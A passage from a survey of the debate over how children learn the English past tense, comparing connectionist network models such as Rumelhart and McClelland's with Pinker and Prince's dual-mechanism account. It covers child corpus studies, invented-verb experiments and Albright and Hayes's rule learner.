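### The jump from 2 regular verbs to 336

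The network began to produce forms like *comed* just as its training list grew from 10 verbs, 2 of them regular, to 420, 336 of them regular. Pinker and Prince argued that this change caused the errors. The output of such a network depends on the mixture of examples it receives, so a suitable mixture could produce nearly any learning curve. Suddenly adding many irregular verbs, for example, could have produced the opposite sequence. The model can therefore explain children's errors only if the mixture of verbs that children learn from changes in a similar way.

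To find out, they used the psychologist Roger Brown's records of three children at five stages, defined by average utterance length, and counted how many of the verbs in each sample were regular.

| | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III | Stage IV | Stage V | Errors like *goed* begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 45% | 43% | 55% | 46% | 54% | Stage III |
| Eve | 55% | 51% | 45% | 48% | 44% | Stage III |
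| Sarah | 61% | 37% | 52% | 43% | 51% | Stage V |

The share stays near one half throughout, with nothing like a move from 20 to 80 per cent. The speech Eve heard was no closer to the network's training. Dan Slobin counted the verbs in 49 hours of it and found that irregular past and present forms together outnumbered regular ones by three to one. The network was trained on *go/went* only ten times before hundreds of regular verbs were added. Pinker and Prince wondered whether 190 rounds on the first ten verbs would have fixed the irregular ones so firmly that the errors never appeared.

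They found the same sequence in plurals, where irregular words never dominate. Only 4 of the 25 most frequent nouns for countable objects are irregular. Yet in the samples, Adam said *feet* nine times before he first said *foots*, and Sarah said *feet* 18 times before she did.

This is strong evidence that the training schedule was unrealistic. It is weaker evidence about the children's whole vocabularies, because each sample contained only 18 to 84 verbs. Small samples are more likely to include common verbs than rare ones, and rare verbs are more often regular. It also does not show that every network needs a jump. Sabatelli's small network got worse and then recovered on an unchanging mixture, and modellers in the 1990s tried to reproduce children's errors without such an abrupt change.

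Pinker and Prince suspected that the onset of the errors depends on a task the network did not have to perform. A child has to notice that *went* is the past tense of *go*, whereas the network always received the two as a pair. Until then, the child may know them as separate words. Adam, for example, said *fell down* ten times in one sample without once saying *fall*. Once children have paired enough verbs, they can find the regular pattern and start to overuse it.

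They gave a similar explanation for *ated*. They thought that children sometimes mistake *ate* for the basic form of the verb and add the regular ending to it, whereas in the network such forms result from blending *ate* with *eated*. If children make this mistake, they should also say *wenting*, and some do. When Kuczaj gave children the basic form, by asking them to turn a sentence about the future into one about the past, errors like *ated* almost disappeared.

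Other matches between the network and children did not favour either side. Pinker and Prince sketched a simple learner that forms a provisional rule from each pair of verb forms, merges rules that make the same change, strengthens a rule with each new example and lets the rules compete. They argued that it too would overregularize. They also predicted which families of irregular verbs children would get wrong most often by counting how many verbs shared each vowel change. The rank correlation with children's error rates was 0.71. The network's correlation was 0.77 in training passes 11 to 15, but fell to 0.31 and then 0.14 in the next two periods. Counting examples and letting patterns compete may therefore be enough to explain the network's match with children, and a system of rules can do both.

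### Blocking, and what it predicts

In Pinker and Prince's own dual-mechanism account, a rule applies to every verb unless memory supplies a form, such as *wrung*, that blocks it. The rule only adds /d/, and general patterns of English pronunciation change that ending in words such as *walked* and *patted*.

Because people have to memorise irregular forms, verbs that are easier to remember should be more likely to stay irregular. Frequency helps memory, and Pinker notes in *Words and Rules*, a later statement of the theory, that the ten most frequent English verbs are all irregular, while over 98 per cent of those that occur only once in a million words are regular. Resemblance also helps, which would explain why *cling*, *sling* and *string* have stayed irregular as a group. Pinker proposes that this memory works partly like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, with links between features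 as well as between words, so speakers can extend the pattern of *clung* to an invented verb like *spling*. In the dual-mechanism account, a network is therefore a reasonable model of the irregular verbs, and the dispute is about the regular ones.

The main prediction is that the regular ending should appear whenever memory fails to supply a form, for whatever reason. Pinker lists about a dozen such circumstances. Childhood is one, since a weak memory for *went* lets the rule produce *goed*, and the others include the following:

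- *Rare forms.* "Forgo the pleasure" is a familiar phrase, but "I forwent the pleasure" sounds odd because few people have heard *forwent* often enough. "I don't know how he afforded it" sounds fine, although *afforded* is also rare in that phrase.
- *Unfamiliar sounds.* Irregular patterns should spread only to verbs that resemble known irregular verbs, while even *ploamph* should take the regular ending.
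- *Words that do not inherit from their last part.* A *workman* is a kind of man, and the plural is *workmen*. A *low-life* is not a kind of life, so the stored plural *lives* cannot pass to the whole word, and people say *low-lifes*.

The theory also predicts that regular plurals should sound wrong inside compound words. Memorised words, including irregular plurals, can go into a compound, but the rule that adds a regular plural applies only after the compound is complete. People accordingly say *mice-infested* but *rat-infested* rather than *rats-infested*. Peter Gordon asked children between three and five what they would call a monster who eats rats, and they almost always said *rat-eater*. For a monster who eats mice, they often said *mice-eater*. Gordon found that parents rarely use either kind of plural in a compound, so the children had little chance to learn the difference by imitation.

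Many of these examples rest on a linguist's judgement of what sounds right. Michael Ullman tested the prediction about rare forms more systematically by asking people to rate several hundred past tenses. For irregular verbs, the ratings rose with the frequency of the past-tense form (a correlation of 0.35, after allowing for how natural the verb itself sounded). For regular verbs, the relationship was not significant (−0.14). We would expect this pattern if people store *forwent* but assemble *afforded* when they need it.

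### One model or all networks

Pinker and Prince distinguished the faults of the 1986 model from those of a wider class of networks. The training schedule and the makeshift procedure for turning output into words were specific to that model. The triples were only one way to represent ordered sounds with unordered units. Encoder–decoder networks later avoided the problem by reading a word sound by sound.

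Other objections apply to any network that represents a word only as a bundle of its features. Such a network has nothing that stands for a particular word, so it has trouble giving *ring* and *wring*, which sound the same, different past tenses (*rang* and *wrung*). It also has nothing that stands for "any verb", so it may fail to extend an ending to verbs unlike those in its training. And a network that can learn almost any correlation does not explain why human languages use so few of the possible ones.

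An early test supported this division. Egedi and Sproat built a network with three layers instead of two and a different learning procedure, code for sounds and method of producing words. Pinker and Prince (1988) wrote, in *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* and the longer letter that went with it, that the new network's successes and failures were almost the same as those of the 1986 model. The only important feature the two networks shared was that they linked the sounds of a verb directly to the sounds of its past tense. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two networks.

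Pinker and Prince expected connectionists to appeal to networks with intermediate layers, which were new in the 1980s. They replied that Rumelhart and McClelland had based their claims on the network they had built, so if the network failed, so did the claims. They also said that nobody could yet predict whether a larger network would learn the past tense. If one did, it might just implement the rules, because researchers had known since 1943 that networks of simple units can carry out logical operations.

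To tell whether a network replaces a rule or implements it, Pinker and Prince proposed asking why the network has its particular structure. The rule is dispensable if the structure follows from general principles about units and connections, but the explanation still depends on the rule if the designer chose the structure to suit it. Some of the 1986 network's structure was chosen this way. For example, when its designers blurred each word's code, they altered the outer sounds of a triple but never the middle one.

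Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, made this kind of objection at length in the same volume of *Cognition*. According to Pinker and Prince, Lachter and Bever argued that the selective blurring partly restores the single speech sound as a unit, which a code made of triples was supposed to do without. They also pointed out that the code has many more units for sounds at the edge of a word, where English adds its past-tense ending, than for the same sounds inside it. So part of what the network appeared to learn about English was already in the code. They subtitled the paper a "constructive critique" and suggested that such models might at least be a powerful way to show the limits of describing behaviour through associations.

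### The exchange with Harnad

In September 1988 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenged Pinker and Prince, on an electronic mailing list about AI, to say whether they thought the past tense was unlearnable, or unlearnable by networks. They denied both. They said that some networks might learn it, and that a network wired to behave like a rule-learning program certainly could. Their conclusion concerned networks that link the sound features of verbs to the sound features of past tenses. They wanted to know how children actually learn, and no proof about what networks can do in principle would answer that.

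Harnad still found their paper ambiguous on the point, and he thought the regular past tense looked learnable from statistics. A learner could sample many verbs and discover that one ending works for most of them, while the exceptions follow local patterns. He did not think the failure of two networks showed otherwise. Pinker and Prince called this an interesting claim and encouraged him to support it with an analysis, but they warned against treating networks as "miraculous wonder tissue" that can do anything.

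Harnad thought it was too early to choose between models of such a small skill by comparing them with children. He first wanted to see which approach could cover more of what people can do. Pinker and Prince sharply disagreed, since data from children were central to their case.

Harnad thought the important difference was whether a designer builds in a system's rules, which he called "theft", or the system learns them from examples, which he called "honest toil". Pinker and Prince had said that a network implements a rule if its designer consults the rule when deciding how to connect it. Harnad asked, "What if you don't WIRE it up but TRAIN it up?" It is unclear how their test applies to that case, because a trained network's structure comes partly from its designer and partly from its examples. If the examples follow a rule, the network may behave as though someone had built the rule in.

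## 1991–2004: Multi-layer networks and the errors children make

Pinker and Prince had criticized a network whose input units connected directly to its output units and whose training jumped from 10 verbs to 420 in one step. In the early 1990s, several groups built networks without these features. At the same time, psychologists began to count children's errors systematically, which gave both sides more precise facts to explain than the old three-stage account.

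### Hidden layers and backpropagation

A single layer of connections adds up the evidence from each input unit separately. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, illustrates the limits of this with a task called "exclusive or", in which the output should come on when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Direct connections can't do this, because if each input can switch on the output alone, both together will too. Adding a hidden layer of two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit responds only to A without B, the other only to B without A, and either can switch on the output.

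A sound's effect on the past tense also depends on the sounds around it. Rumelhart and McClelland handled this by coding each sound together with its neighbours, so they chose the useful combinations in advance. A network with a hidden layer can learn useful combinations during training.

The perceptron procedure of 1986 cannot train hidden units, because nobody specifies what state a hidden unit should be in. Backpropagation works out each hidden unit's share of the error instead. It needs units whose activity changes smoothly with their net input, usually according to the formula 1/(1 + e^(−net)). For each verb, it does the following:

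1. It takes the difference between each output unit's target, t, and its actual activity, o, and multiplies this by o(1 − o), the unit's sensitivity to a change in its input. The result is the unit's error signal.
2. It gives each hidden unit an error signal by adding up the signals of the output units, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to it, and multiplying the total by the hidden unit's own sensitivity.
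3. It changes each weight by a small constant times the activity of the sending unit times the error signal of the receiving unit.

Suppose an output unit has an activity of 0.2 and should be at 1. Its error signal is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A hidden unit with an activity of 0.5, connected only to this output unit by a weight of 2, gets a signal of 2 × 0.128 × 0.25 = 0.064. The hidden unit's incoming weights then change so that it is slightly more active the next time the same verb appears.

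The procedure can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. Plunkett points out, however, that such a network can in principle represent any smooth function. This weakens the suspicion that networks cannot learn the past tense, but not Pinker and Prince's complaint that they can learn too much.

### Many verbs or many repetitions

In 1991 Plunkett and Marchman, in *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, trained a network with one hidden layer on changes modelled on English verbs. Marchman and Plunkett (1989), in *Token Frequency and Phonological Predictability in a Pattern Association Network*, had already described simulations of this kind. The network had 20 input, 20 hidden and 20 output units, and its vocabulary consisted of 500 invented verbs, each three sounds long:

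- 410 regular verbs took a suffix, like *walk/walked*;
- nearly 70 changed their vowel, like *ring/rang*;
- 20 stayed the same, like *hit/hit*;
- 2 had an arbitrary past tense, like *go/went*.

The training included all 500 verbs from the start. Marchman and Plunkett kept the size of each class constant and varied how often its verbs appeared in each pass through the vocabulary. In one series of simulations they assigned verbs to classes almost at random, so a verb's sound gave hardly any clue to its class. In another they imitated English: every unchanging verb ended in a sound like *t* or *d*, and every vowel-change verb had one of eleven endings, although some regular verbs had these endings too.

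The network often learned a verb with an arbitrary past tense, then gave it the regular suffix, as in *goed*, and later recovered. Since the vocabulary never changed, a jump in the number of regular verbs could not have caused the errors. Plunkett's explanation is that the network uses the same weights for every verb, so adjusting them to fit the regular majority disturbs what it has learned about the others. Accuracy dipped on particular verbs rather than across the whole vocabulary. Some verbs whose past tense matches the stem, for example, went from correct to regular to vowel-changing forms before the network settled on the right answer.

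The network learned arbitrary verbs only if there were few of them and each appeared more than about 20 times per pass. This is because learning *go/went* does not help with any other verb, and every verb that sounds like *go* but takes a suffix shifts the shared weights away from producing *went*. Only repetitions of *go* can shift them back. Each regular verb can be rare because learning one helps with the others.

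Repeating one verb does much less to make a pattern general than training on many different verbs. A network trained a thousand times on *walk/walked* can get it right by relying on the particular sounds of *walk*, which does little to make it add the suffix to *rick*. If it is trained on hundreds of verbs that share almost nothing except the suffix, the weights that work for all of them cannot depend much on any particular sounds, so they will also work for a new verb. In Plunkett's summary, high token frequency (many repetitions of the same verb) keeps a pattern's influence local, and high type frequency (many different verbs) extends it. Real languages seem to fit this account, since their arbitrary forms are generally few and very common.

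These networks were not good models of a competent speaker, since none in the random series mastered all four classes. When vowel-change verbs were fairly numerous and very frequent, performance on regular verbs dropped sharply. Clues from sound helped, and in several simulations the network learned every verb that stays the same in the past tense. But its most common mistake with regular verbs was still to leave them unchanged. Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell noted that the 1991 network showed U-shaped learning but never completely mastered the past tense.

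Children do not start out with 500 verbs, so in *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman added verbs to the training gradually and tested the network on old and new verbs along the way. The network first learned verbs one at a time, as if by rote. As its vocabulary grew, it began to treat verbs systematically and became prone to errors on irregular ones. The timing of this shift depended on how many regular and irregular verbs it had been trained on, and on how far the irregular ones fell into groups that sound alike. Plunkett and Marchman concluded that a single mechanism could produce this change, which others had explained by the addition of a rule to memory.

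Marcus disputed that the network matched children. He pointed out that its training switched abruptly from a slow pace that let it learn each irregular verb individually to a fast one that forced it to generalize. In *The acquisition of the English past tense in children* (1995), he argued that the network's U-shaped development appeared only after this switch, whereas children's does not depend on such a change. He added that children overregularize vowel-change verbs more often than verbs that stay the same in the past tense, but the network did the reverse. He also noted that when less than half of the initial vocabulary was regular, the network failed to extend the regular pattern to new verbs that did not resemble any irregular family. This would be a serious limitation if some languages have a default ending that few words take.

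### Real verbs and a contest over accuracy

MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, returned to real English verbs. They replaced the 1986 code of overlapping triples with a template, a fixed row of slots for consonants and vowels. In *bet*, the *b* goes in the first consonant slot, the vowel in the first vowel slot after that, and the *t* in the next consonant slot. The template records the order of the sounds but excludes verbs that do not fit it. Their network had two hidden layers of 200 units each, and connections that copied the input directly to the output. These connections addressed Pinker and Prince's complaint about copying by building in the ability to copy.

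MacWhinney and Leinbach trained the network on 1,650 verbs, 118 of them irregular. After 24,000 passes it still got 11 irregular past tenses wrong. They then tested it on 13 irregular verbs that were not in its training data, and it got 9 wrong. These errors matter little, because nobody can reliably guess the past tense of an unfamiliar irregular verb. They did not run the more important test of whether the network could inflect new regular verbs. They did challenge their opponents to build a competing symbolic model (one that works with explicit symbols and rules).

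The computer scientist Charles Ling accepted the challenge in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), which described a program that learns decision trees, or branching sequences of questions about the sounds of a verb. Each tree predicts one sound of the past tense, and each branch is in effect a small rule. For example, if the fourth sound is *k* and the verb ends there, the fifth sound of the past tense is *t*, as in *milked*.

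The trees also need a way to handle sounds that never occurred in a given position during training. If the program has been trained only on *afford*, *eat*, *launch* and *leave*, and is then given *create*, an ordinary decision tree would choose the most common first sound among the examples, so the past tense of *create* might begin with *l*. Ling's program used either this strategy or copying the input, whichever fitted more of the training examples. Copying worked for any sound, including one that had never occurred in that position.

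Ling trained both kinds of model on 500 verbs and tested them on 500 others. Averaged over three runs, the decision trees got 76.3 per cent of the new verbs right and the network 56.6 per cent. But the trees worked with whole speech sounds, while the network worked with features such as "front" and "nasal". When Ling gave the trees the same features, their score fell to 54.4 per cent. The result therefore reflects the coding, and the copying it made possible, more than the difference between symbols and networks. The coding alone was not enough to close the gap, since a network with one unit per speech sound scored 55.6 per cent, no better than the original network.

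Bullinaria (1994) replied to Ling within months in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs: Connectionism Fights Back*. He thought that Ling had picked an unusually weak network. A network that uses a template has to learn about *k* separately for each slot. Bullinaria's network, which had 300 hidden units, moved a 13-character window along the verb and produced one sound at a time, so it learned each sound once for all positions. Two markers at the end of each verb left room for the suffix, and the network learned during training which output sound went with which input sound.

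On the mixed test with 500 training verbs, this network scored 82.9 per cent. It beat Ling's trees on regular verbs, by 89.5 to 82.4 per cent, and lost on irregular ones, by 16.2 to 23.9 per cent. When both the training and the test verbs were all regular, the percentages of correct past tenses for new verbs were as follows:

| Training verbs | Bullinaria's network | Ling's decision trees | Ling's network, with copy connections |
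|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.3 | 55.4 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 83.6 | 72.9 | 34.6 |
| 300 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 59.8 |
| 500 | 99.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 92.0 |

Bullinaria used the same list of verbs as Ling but different random samples, so the comparison is not exact. Ling had also found that a better template, with a separate place for the suffix, raised his trees' score on the mixed test to 82.8 per cent, almost the same as Bullinaria's.

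The contest showed that a network without an explicit rule can inflect new regular verbs almost perfectly, but it could not show how people do it. Ling admitted that his trees did not model the dual-mechanism account, since they handled regular and irregular verbs with one procedure. A win for them would therefore not have been evidence for a rule working alongside a separate memory. Neither program learned under a child's conditions. Bullinaria ignored word frequency because simulating it would have taken too much computing, and his network showed no large U-shaped dip. He called the moving window psychologically implausible in many respects.

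A more informative difference is how each program copies. When Ling's program chooses copying, it copies whatever sound is there. Bullinaria's network learned to copy each sound separately. Given the *sh* sound alone, one of his trained networks produced nothing, because it had learned from *catch/caught* and *teach/taught* that this sound sometimes disappears. The network also could not be expected to copy a sound missing from its training, although Bullinaria thought a different way of encoding the sounds would fix this. A high score on ordinary English verbs hides this difference because most of those verbs are made of familiar sounds.

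### What the first large count found

In *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Marcus and his co-workers used 11,521 irregular past tenses to test what the models implied about children. They calculated each child's error rate as the share of overregularized forms among all the irregular past tenses the child tried to mark. The median was only 2.5 per cent, which fits their account, in which errors are lapses of memory and should become rarer with practice. Marcus gives average rates of 4.2 per cent for preschoolers, 2.5 per cent for first graders and 1 per cent for fourth graders, while adults make such an error about once in 25,000 opportunities. These figures count against the 1986 network, but they don't rule out a single mechanism, because a network with a different vocabulary or training schedule might make fewer errors.

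Children use correct forms for a long time before their first error, which fits the idea that they rely on memory before they learn the rule. A single network can also reproduce this pattern if it learns the first irregular verbs before the regular pattern is strong enough to interfere. Since both explanations fit, it matters what causes the errors to begin. If the cause is a growing majority of regular verbs, errors should increase with the number or share of regular verbs. Marcus and his co-workers found no such relationship in parents' speech, children's speech or children's vocabularies. The regular share of a child's vocabulary grew more slowly during the period of errors than before it. Because recordings don't capture every word a child knows, they also estimated vocabulary size with a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated samples.

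They found a better predictor in the child's use of regular verbs. Young children often leave off the past-tense ending, as in "yesterday I walk", and overregularization began when they started using the ending most of the time. Adam used it where English requires it 8 per cent of the time before his first overregularization and 73 per cent afterwards. For Sarah the figures were 44 and 85 per cent, and for Eve 11 and 66 per cent. This timing does not clearly favour either side. On the dual-mechanism account, a child cannot misapply a rule before having it, and a network that has begun to use the regular ending widely should also begin to use it on the wrong verbs.

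Word frequency doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. The more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child overregularized it. The correlation averaged −0.34 and was negative for 18 of 19 children. Frequently hearing *went* strengthens a memory trace in the rule account and a set of connections in the network account.

The influence of similar verbs is a sharper test. In a network, similar irregular verbs such as *rang* and *drank* should help a child produce *sang*, while similar regular verbs such as *healed* and *peeled* should pull *felt* towards *feeled*. In the dual-mechanism account, only the similar irregular verbs, which are stored in memory, should matter. Marcus and his co-workers found that similar irregular verbs protected a verb from errors and that similar regular verbs did not make errors more likely. This favours the dual-mechanism account, but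 the protective effect was small. It went in the expected direction for 16 of 19 children, with an average correlation of only −0.08. Since even this effect was so weak, failing to find an effect of regular verbs is not strong evidence that there is none.

Any account also has to explain why children stop making these errors, since parents seldom correct them usefully. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, an earlier version of the study, quote a child who reported that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult asked whether the teacher had *held* them tightly, and the child answered, "No, she holded them loosely." In the blocking account, the child only needs to hear *held* often enough to remember it reliably. In competing accounts, the child at first accepts both *held* and *holded*, and gradually drops *holded* because nobody else says it.

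### Errors that small samples hide

A calculation shows why Maratsos expected low overall error rates even if the two forms compete. Suppose a child starts with no preference between *saw* and *seed*, and the error rate falls steadily from 50 per cent to zero as the child hears more examples of *saw*. The average rate over this period is 25 per cent. If the period lasts ten weeks and the recordings cover 150 weeks, the error rate across all the recordings is less than 2 per cent. With a common verb, the child may have finished learning before the recordings begin.

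Pooling all the verbs hides errors on the less common ones, because a few common verbs supply most of the data. In the records of Abe, the child with the most errors, *say* alone counted for almost twice as much as all the verbs he used fewer than ten times on tape. Adam's overall error rate was 3.6 per cent, but for verbs recorded one to nine times it was 54 per cent. The recordings covered only about 45 minutes a week, which Maratsos took to be roughly a fiftieth of a child's speech, so a verb recorded five times may have been said hundreds of times.

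Marcus and his co-workers had excluded rare verbs because a single error changes their error rates so much. Maratsos replied that a group of rare verbs gives a more reliable figure than any one of them. Marcus's group had also suggested that the child may simply not have learned the irregular form yet, which would leave nothing to block the rule. Abe's record is better evidence on this point, because he said *ate* in the first month of recording and then overregularized *eat* for months. Of his 15 most frequent verbs, eight recovered only after long periods of error, three never clearly improved, and three were almost free of errors throughout. Only *fall* showed the sudden drop in errors after the first correct form that Maratsos thought blocking predicted.

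Marcus and his co-workers had called Abe's verbs "chaotic". Maratsos thought they were fairly orderly, since error rates fell as verb frequency rose and the sounds of the verbs accounted for some of the remaining differences. But Abe was unusual, and Maratsos did not claim that his case refuted mental rules. A learner with rules could let two forms compete until one won out with experience. Persistent errors therefore count against immediate blocking and the argument for rules that relied on it, but they do not show that children use a network.

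Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, addressed the sampling problem by analysing 330 hours of one boy, whom they called Brian, talking with his mother between the ages of two and four. She recorded an hour on about five days a week for the first 14 months, and then on four or five days a month. During the recording weeks, this captured an estimated 8 to 10 per cent of his speech.

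Brian produced 1,263 correct irregular past tenses and 107 overregularized ones, an error rate of 7.8 per cent. This is higher than the usual figure but far below Abe's 24 per cent. The rate was not steady. It rose to 43.5 per cent in one sample just before his third birthday. It also depended strongly on how common the verb was:

| Correct past tenses Brian produced on tape | Number of verbs | Mother's average uses per verb | Average error rate |
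|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29 | 52 | 23.1% |
| 10–49 | 16 | 157 | 13.8% |
| 50–99 | 3 | 736 | 14.3% |
| 100 or more | 4 | 961 | 1.9% |

The verbs in the middle rows are hard for blocking to explain. If the recordings caught a tenth of what Brian and his mother said, he had said the correct forms hundreds of times and heard them thousands of times, yet he still made errors. On tape, his mother used *went* 1,040 times and Brian used it 21 times before he first said *goed*. He then made 11 errors on the verb over about two months. With *come*, the errors lasted almost a year and made up about a quarter of his past-tense uses of the verb. A defender of blocking could reply that a memory needs thousands of repetitions to become reliable. Maslen and colleagues objected that rare irregular verbs would then hardly ever become reliable, and children would make far more errors than anyone has observed.

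Ten of Brian's 11 errors on *drive* were *droved*. To say *droved*, he must have retrieved *drove*, which should have blocked the regular ending. Pinker and Prince had suggested that children who make such errors mistake the past tense for the basic form of the verb, but Brian already used *drive*.

Maslen and colleagues used Brian's plurals to test the effect of type frequency again. More than 98 per cent of English nouns are regular, compared with about 86 per cent of common verbs, yet Marcus had found no significant difference between children's error rates for the two. Brian's errors on nouns began three months before his errors on verbs, and were at first more frequent. His errors on verbs became continuous at two years and ten months, a month after regular verbs first outnumbered irregular ones in his monthly samples. Maslen and colleagues took this as evidence that a growing majority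 of regular words drives the errors. They studied only one child, however, and he may have learned a plural rule before a past-tense rule, which would also make errors on nouns appear first. He was using hundreds of regular plurals a month long before he used many regular past tenses.

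## 1991–2018: Invented verbs and the effect of sound and meaning

Children's errors on real verbs depend partly on how often they have heard each verb, so it is hard to tell what they do when they have no past tense to remember. Invented verbs avoid this problem and can show whether people add *-ed* equally readily to every verb, as the dual-mechanism account holds, or less readily to verbs unlike the regular ones they know, as a single-mechanism account would suggest. Under both accounts, resemblance to known verbs affects irregular patterns, so the useful comparison is how people use the regular ending.

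In 1983, the linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder had tested irregular patterns by asking people for the past tense of invented verbs. Of those asked, 44 per cent turned *spling* into *splung*, following the pattern of *string* and *cling*. Only 24 per cent turned *shink* into *shunk*, and 7 per cent turned *sid* into *sud*. Bybee and Moder suspected that regular forms might also spread by resemblance, but nobody had the data to test this.

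### Plip and ploamph

In *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, Prasada and Pinker (1993) collected those data with 60 invented verbs. Half of them resembled irregular verbs to varying degrees. *Spling* is close to *string* and *cling*, *ning* is further away, and *nist* is further still. The other half resembled regular verbs to varying degrees. *Plip* rhymes with 18 common regular verbs, such as *clip* and *trip*. *Smaig* combines sounds in a way that no English verb does, and *ploamph* ends in a way that English pronunciation does not allow.

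People might not have been able to form a past tense for the invented verb *ploamph*, since speakers sometimes cannot find a form that sounds right even for a real verb. When asked to complete "I stride, I strode, I have ...", most are unhappy with both *stridden* and *strided*.

In two experiments, 42 people rated past tenses of invented verbs on a scale from 1 to 7. As expected, *splung* got high ratings and *nust* got low ones. People might rate the regular form *ploamphed* below *plipped* just because *ploamph* sounds worse than *plip*, so Prasada and Pinker also asked for a rating of each bare verb. The *-ed* forms of odd-sounding verbs got lower ratings than those of ordinary-sounding ones, but the lower ratings of the bare verbs accounted for the whole difference.

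In the third experiment, 24 people read a definition of each verb and filled in a blank in a sentence. On average, they gave irregular-looking answers for 5.9 out of 10 verbs like *spling*, 4.6 like *ning* and 3.7 like *nist*. They nearly always used *-ed* for the verbs in the other half of the list. The average rating of the bare verbs was 5.7 for those like *plip* and 3.8 for those like *ploamph*, but people's ratings of their own *-ed* forms barely differed, at 5.5 and 5.3.

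Prasada and Pinker then gave the same verbs to Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, which they had trained on 422 real verbs. The table shows how many verbs out of ten the network gave a regular past tense. For the last column, they trained a version only to repeat each verb unchanged and counted the verbs it repeated correctly.

| Invented verbs | People | Network | Network trained on regular verbs only | Network trained to repeat verbs |
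|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like *plip* | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Like *smaig* | 9.2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Like *ploamph* | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The network could repeat strange verbs well, so their sounds were not the obstacle. Removing irregular verbs from the training barely helped, so competition from them was not the obstacle either. The network also produced odd past tenses, such as *imin* for *smeeb*, *bro* for *ploanth* and *freezled* for *frilg*. People gave odd answers too, such as *krilgated* for *krilg*, but only rarely.

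Part of this failure is specific to the 1986 model. Prasada and Pinker thought that the extra units its code has for the edges of words made it easier to repeat a verb than to add something to it. They also conceded that adults know thousands of regular verbs, while the network was trained on only 341, but argued that more English verbs would not help with *ploamph*, because no English verb sounds like that. Bullinaria's later network inflected new regular verbs almost perfectly, but those were real verbs made of familiar sounds, so they did not test how it would handle a verb like *ploamph*.

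The human result is more compatible with analogy than it looks. Eddington (2000), in *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, reported that two models that work only by comparing new verbs with stored ones could reproduce the responses of Prasada and Pinker's participants. Failing to find an effect of resemblance is also weaker evidence than finding one, and the small drop from 9.5 to 8.9, though not statistically significant, was in the direction that analogy predicts. Prasada and Pinker distinguished a strong version of their theory, in which people never store regular forms, from a weaker one, in which stored regular forms slightly help similar new verbs. Even on the weaker version, the regular ending should never fail outright.

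### Building rules from pairs of words

Prasada and Pinker asked whether strangeness stops people from using *-ed*. Albright and Hayes asked whether *-ed* suits some perfectly ordinary-sounding verbs better than others. They expected that it would, because they had a learning program that finds many rules for the regular past tense, each with its own degree of reliability. Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, describe how it works:

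1. The program compares a verb with its past tense and separates what changes from what stays the same. From *miss/missed* it gets a rule for one word: add *t* after the sounds of *miss*. *Press/pressed* gives another.
2. It looks for rules that make the same change and merges them. Working outwards from the change, it keeps the sounds that the two words share, here *s*. It reduces the next sound to the features that the two words have in common, and ignores everything beyond that. The result is "add *t* to a verb that ends in *s* after a short vowel like those in *miss* and *press*".
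3. It does the same with every further verb, comparing it with all the rules found so far, and it keeps the narrow rules along with the broad ones.

Albright and Hayes call this minimal generalization, because each new rule is the narrowest one that covers both its sources. Broad rules still emerge as the program compares more varied verbs, which have little in common. After a few dozen verbs, the program has a rule that adds *d* to any verb.

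Albright and Hayes's program first has to discover that *-ed* is one ending with three pronunciations. It starts with a list of sound sequences that English does not allow, such as two *d*s at the end of a word. When a rule turns *need* into the impossible *needd*, the program compares this with the real form, *needed*, and infers that a vowel goes between the two consonants. Albright and Hayes justify the list by citing experiments in which infants seem to know which sound sequences their language allows.

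### How far to trust a rule

The program tests each rule on the verbs it was trained on. A rule's scope is the number of these verbs it could apply to, and its hits are the number for which it gives the right past tense. Its reliability is its hits divided by its scope.

This is not enough by itself, because a rule that is right for 5 verbs out of 5 has a higher reliability than one that is right for 990 out of 1,000, although the second is safer to bet on. The program therefore lowers the score of a rule that has little evidence behind it. It first computes

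p = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

and then

confidence = p − z × √(p(1 − p) / scope)

where z sets how severe the penalty is. With z at 1.15, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| Hits out of scope | Reliability | p | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.655 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.917 | 0.775 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

Hayes (2009), in *Embedding Grammar in a Quantitative Framework*, uses the invented verb *spling* to explain why a rule's accuracy and the number of verbs behind it both matter. One rule that turns *spling* into *splung* is based on only three verbs, *cling*, *fling* and *sling*, but is right about all of them. People gave *splung* an average rating of 5.45 and *splinged* 4.36. *Splinged* would have won easily if only the number of verbs mattered, and *splung* would have been much further ahead if only accuracy mattered.

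To inflect a new verb, the program tries every change it knows. Each resulting form gets the confidence of the best rule that produces it, so one verb can have several possible past tenses with different scores. For *plim*, Hayes gives the following:

| Past tense | People's rating (1 to 7) | Program's score (0 to 1) | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *plimmed* | 6.1 | 0.97 | add *d* after sounds like *b* and *m* |
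| *plum* | 4.2 | 0.41 | change the vowel to that of *plum* between a voiced consonant and a nasal |
| *plam* | 3.6 | 0.19 | change the vowel to that of *plam* between a sound like *l* or *r* and a nasal |

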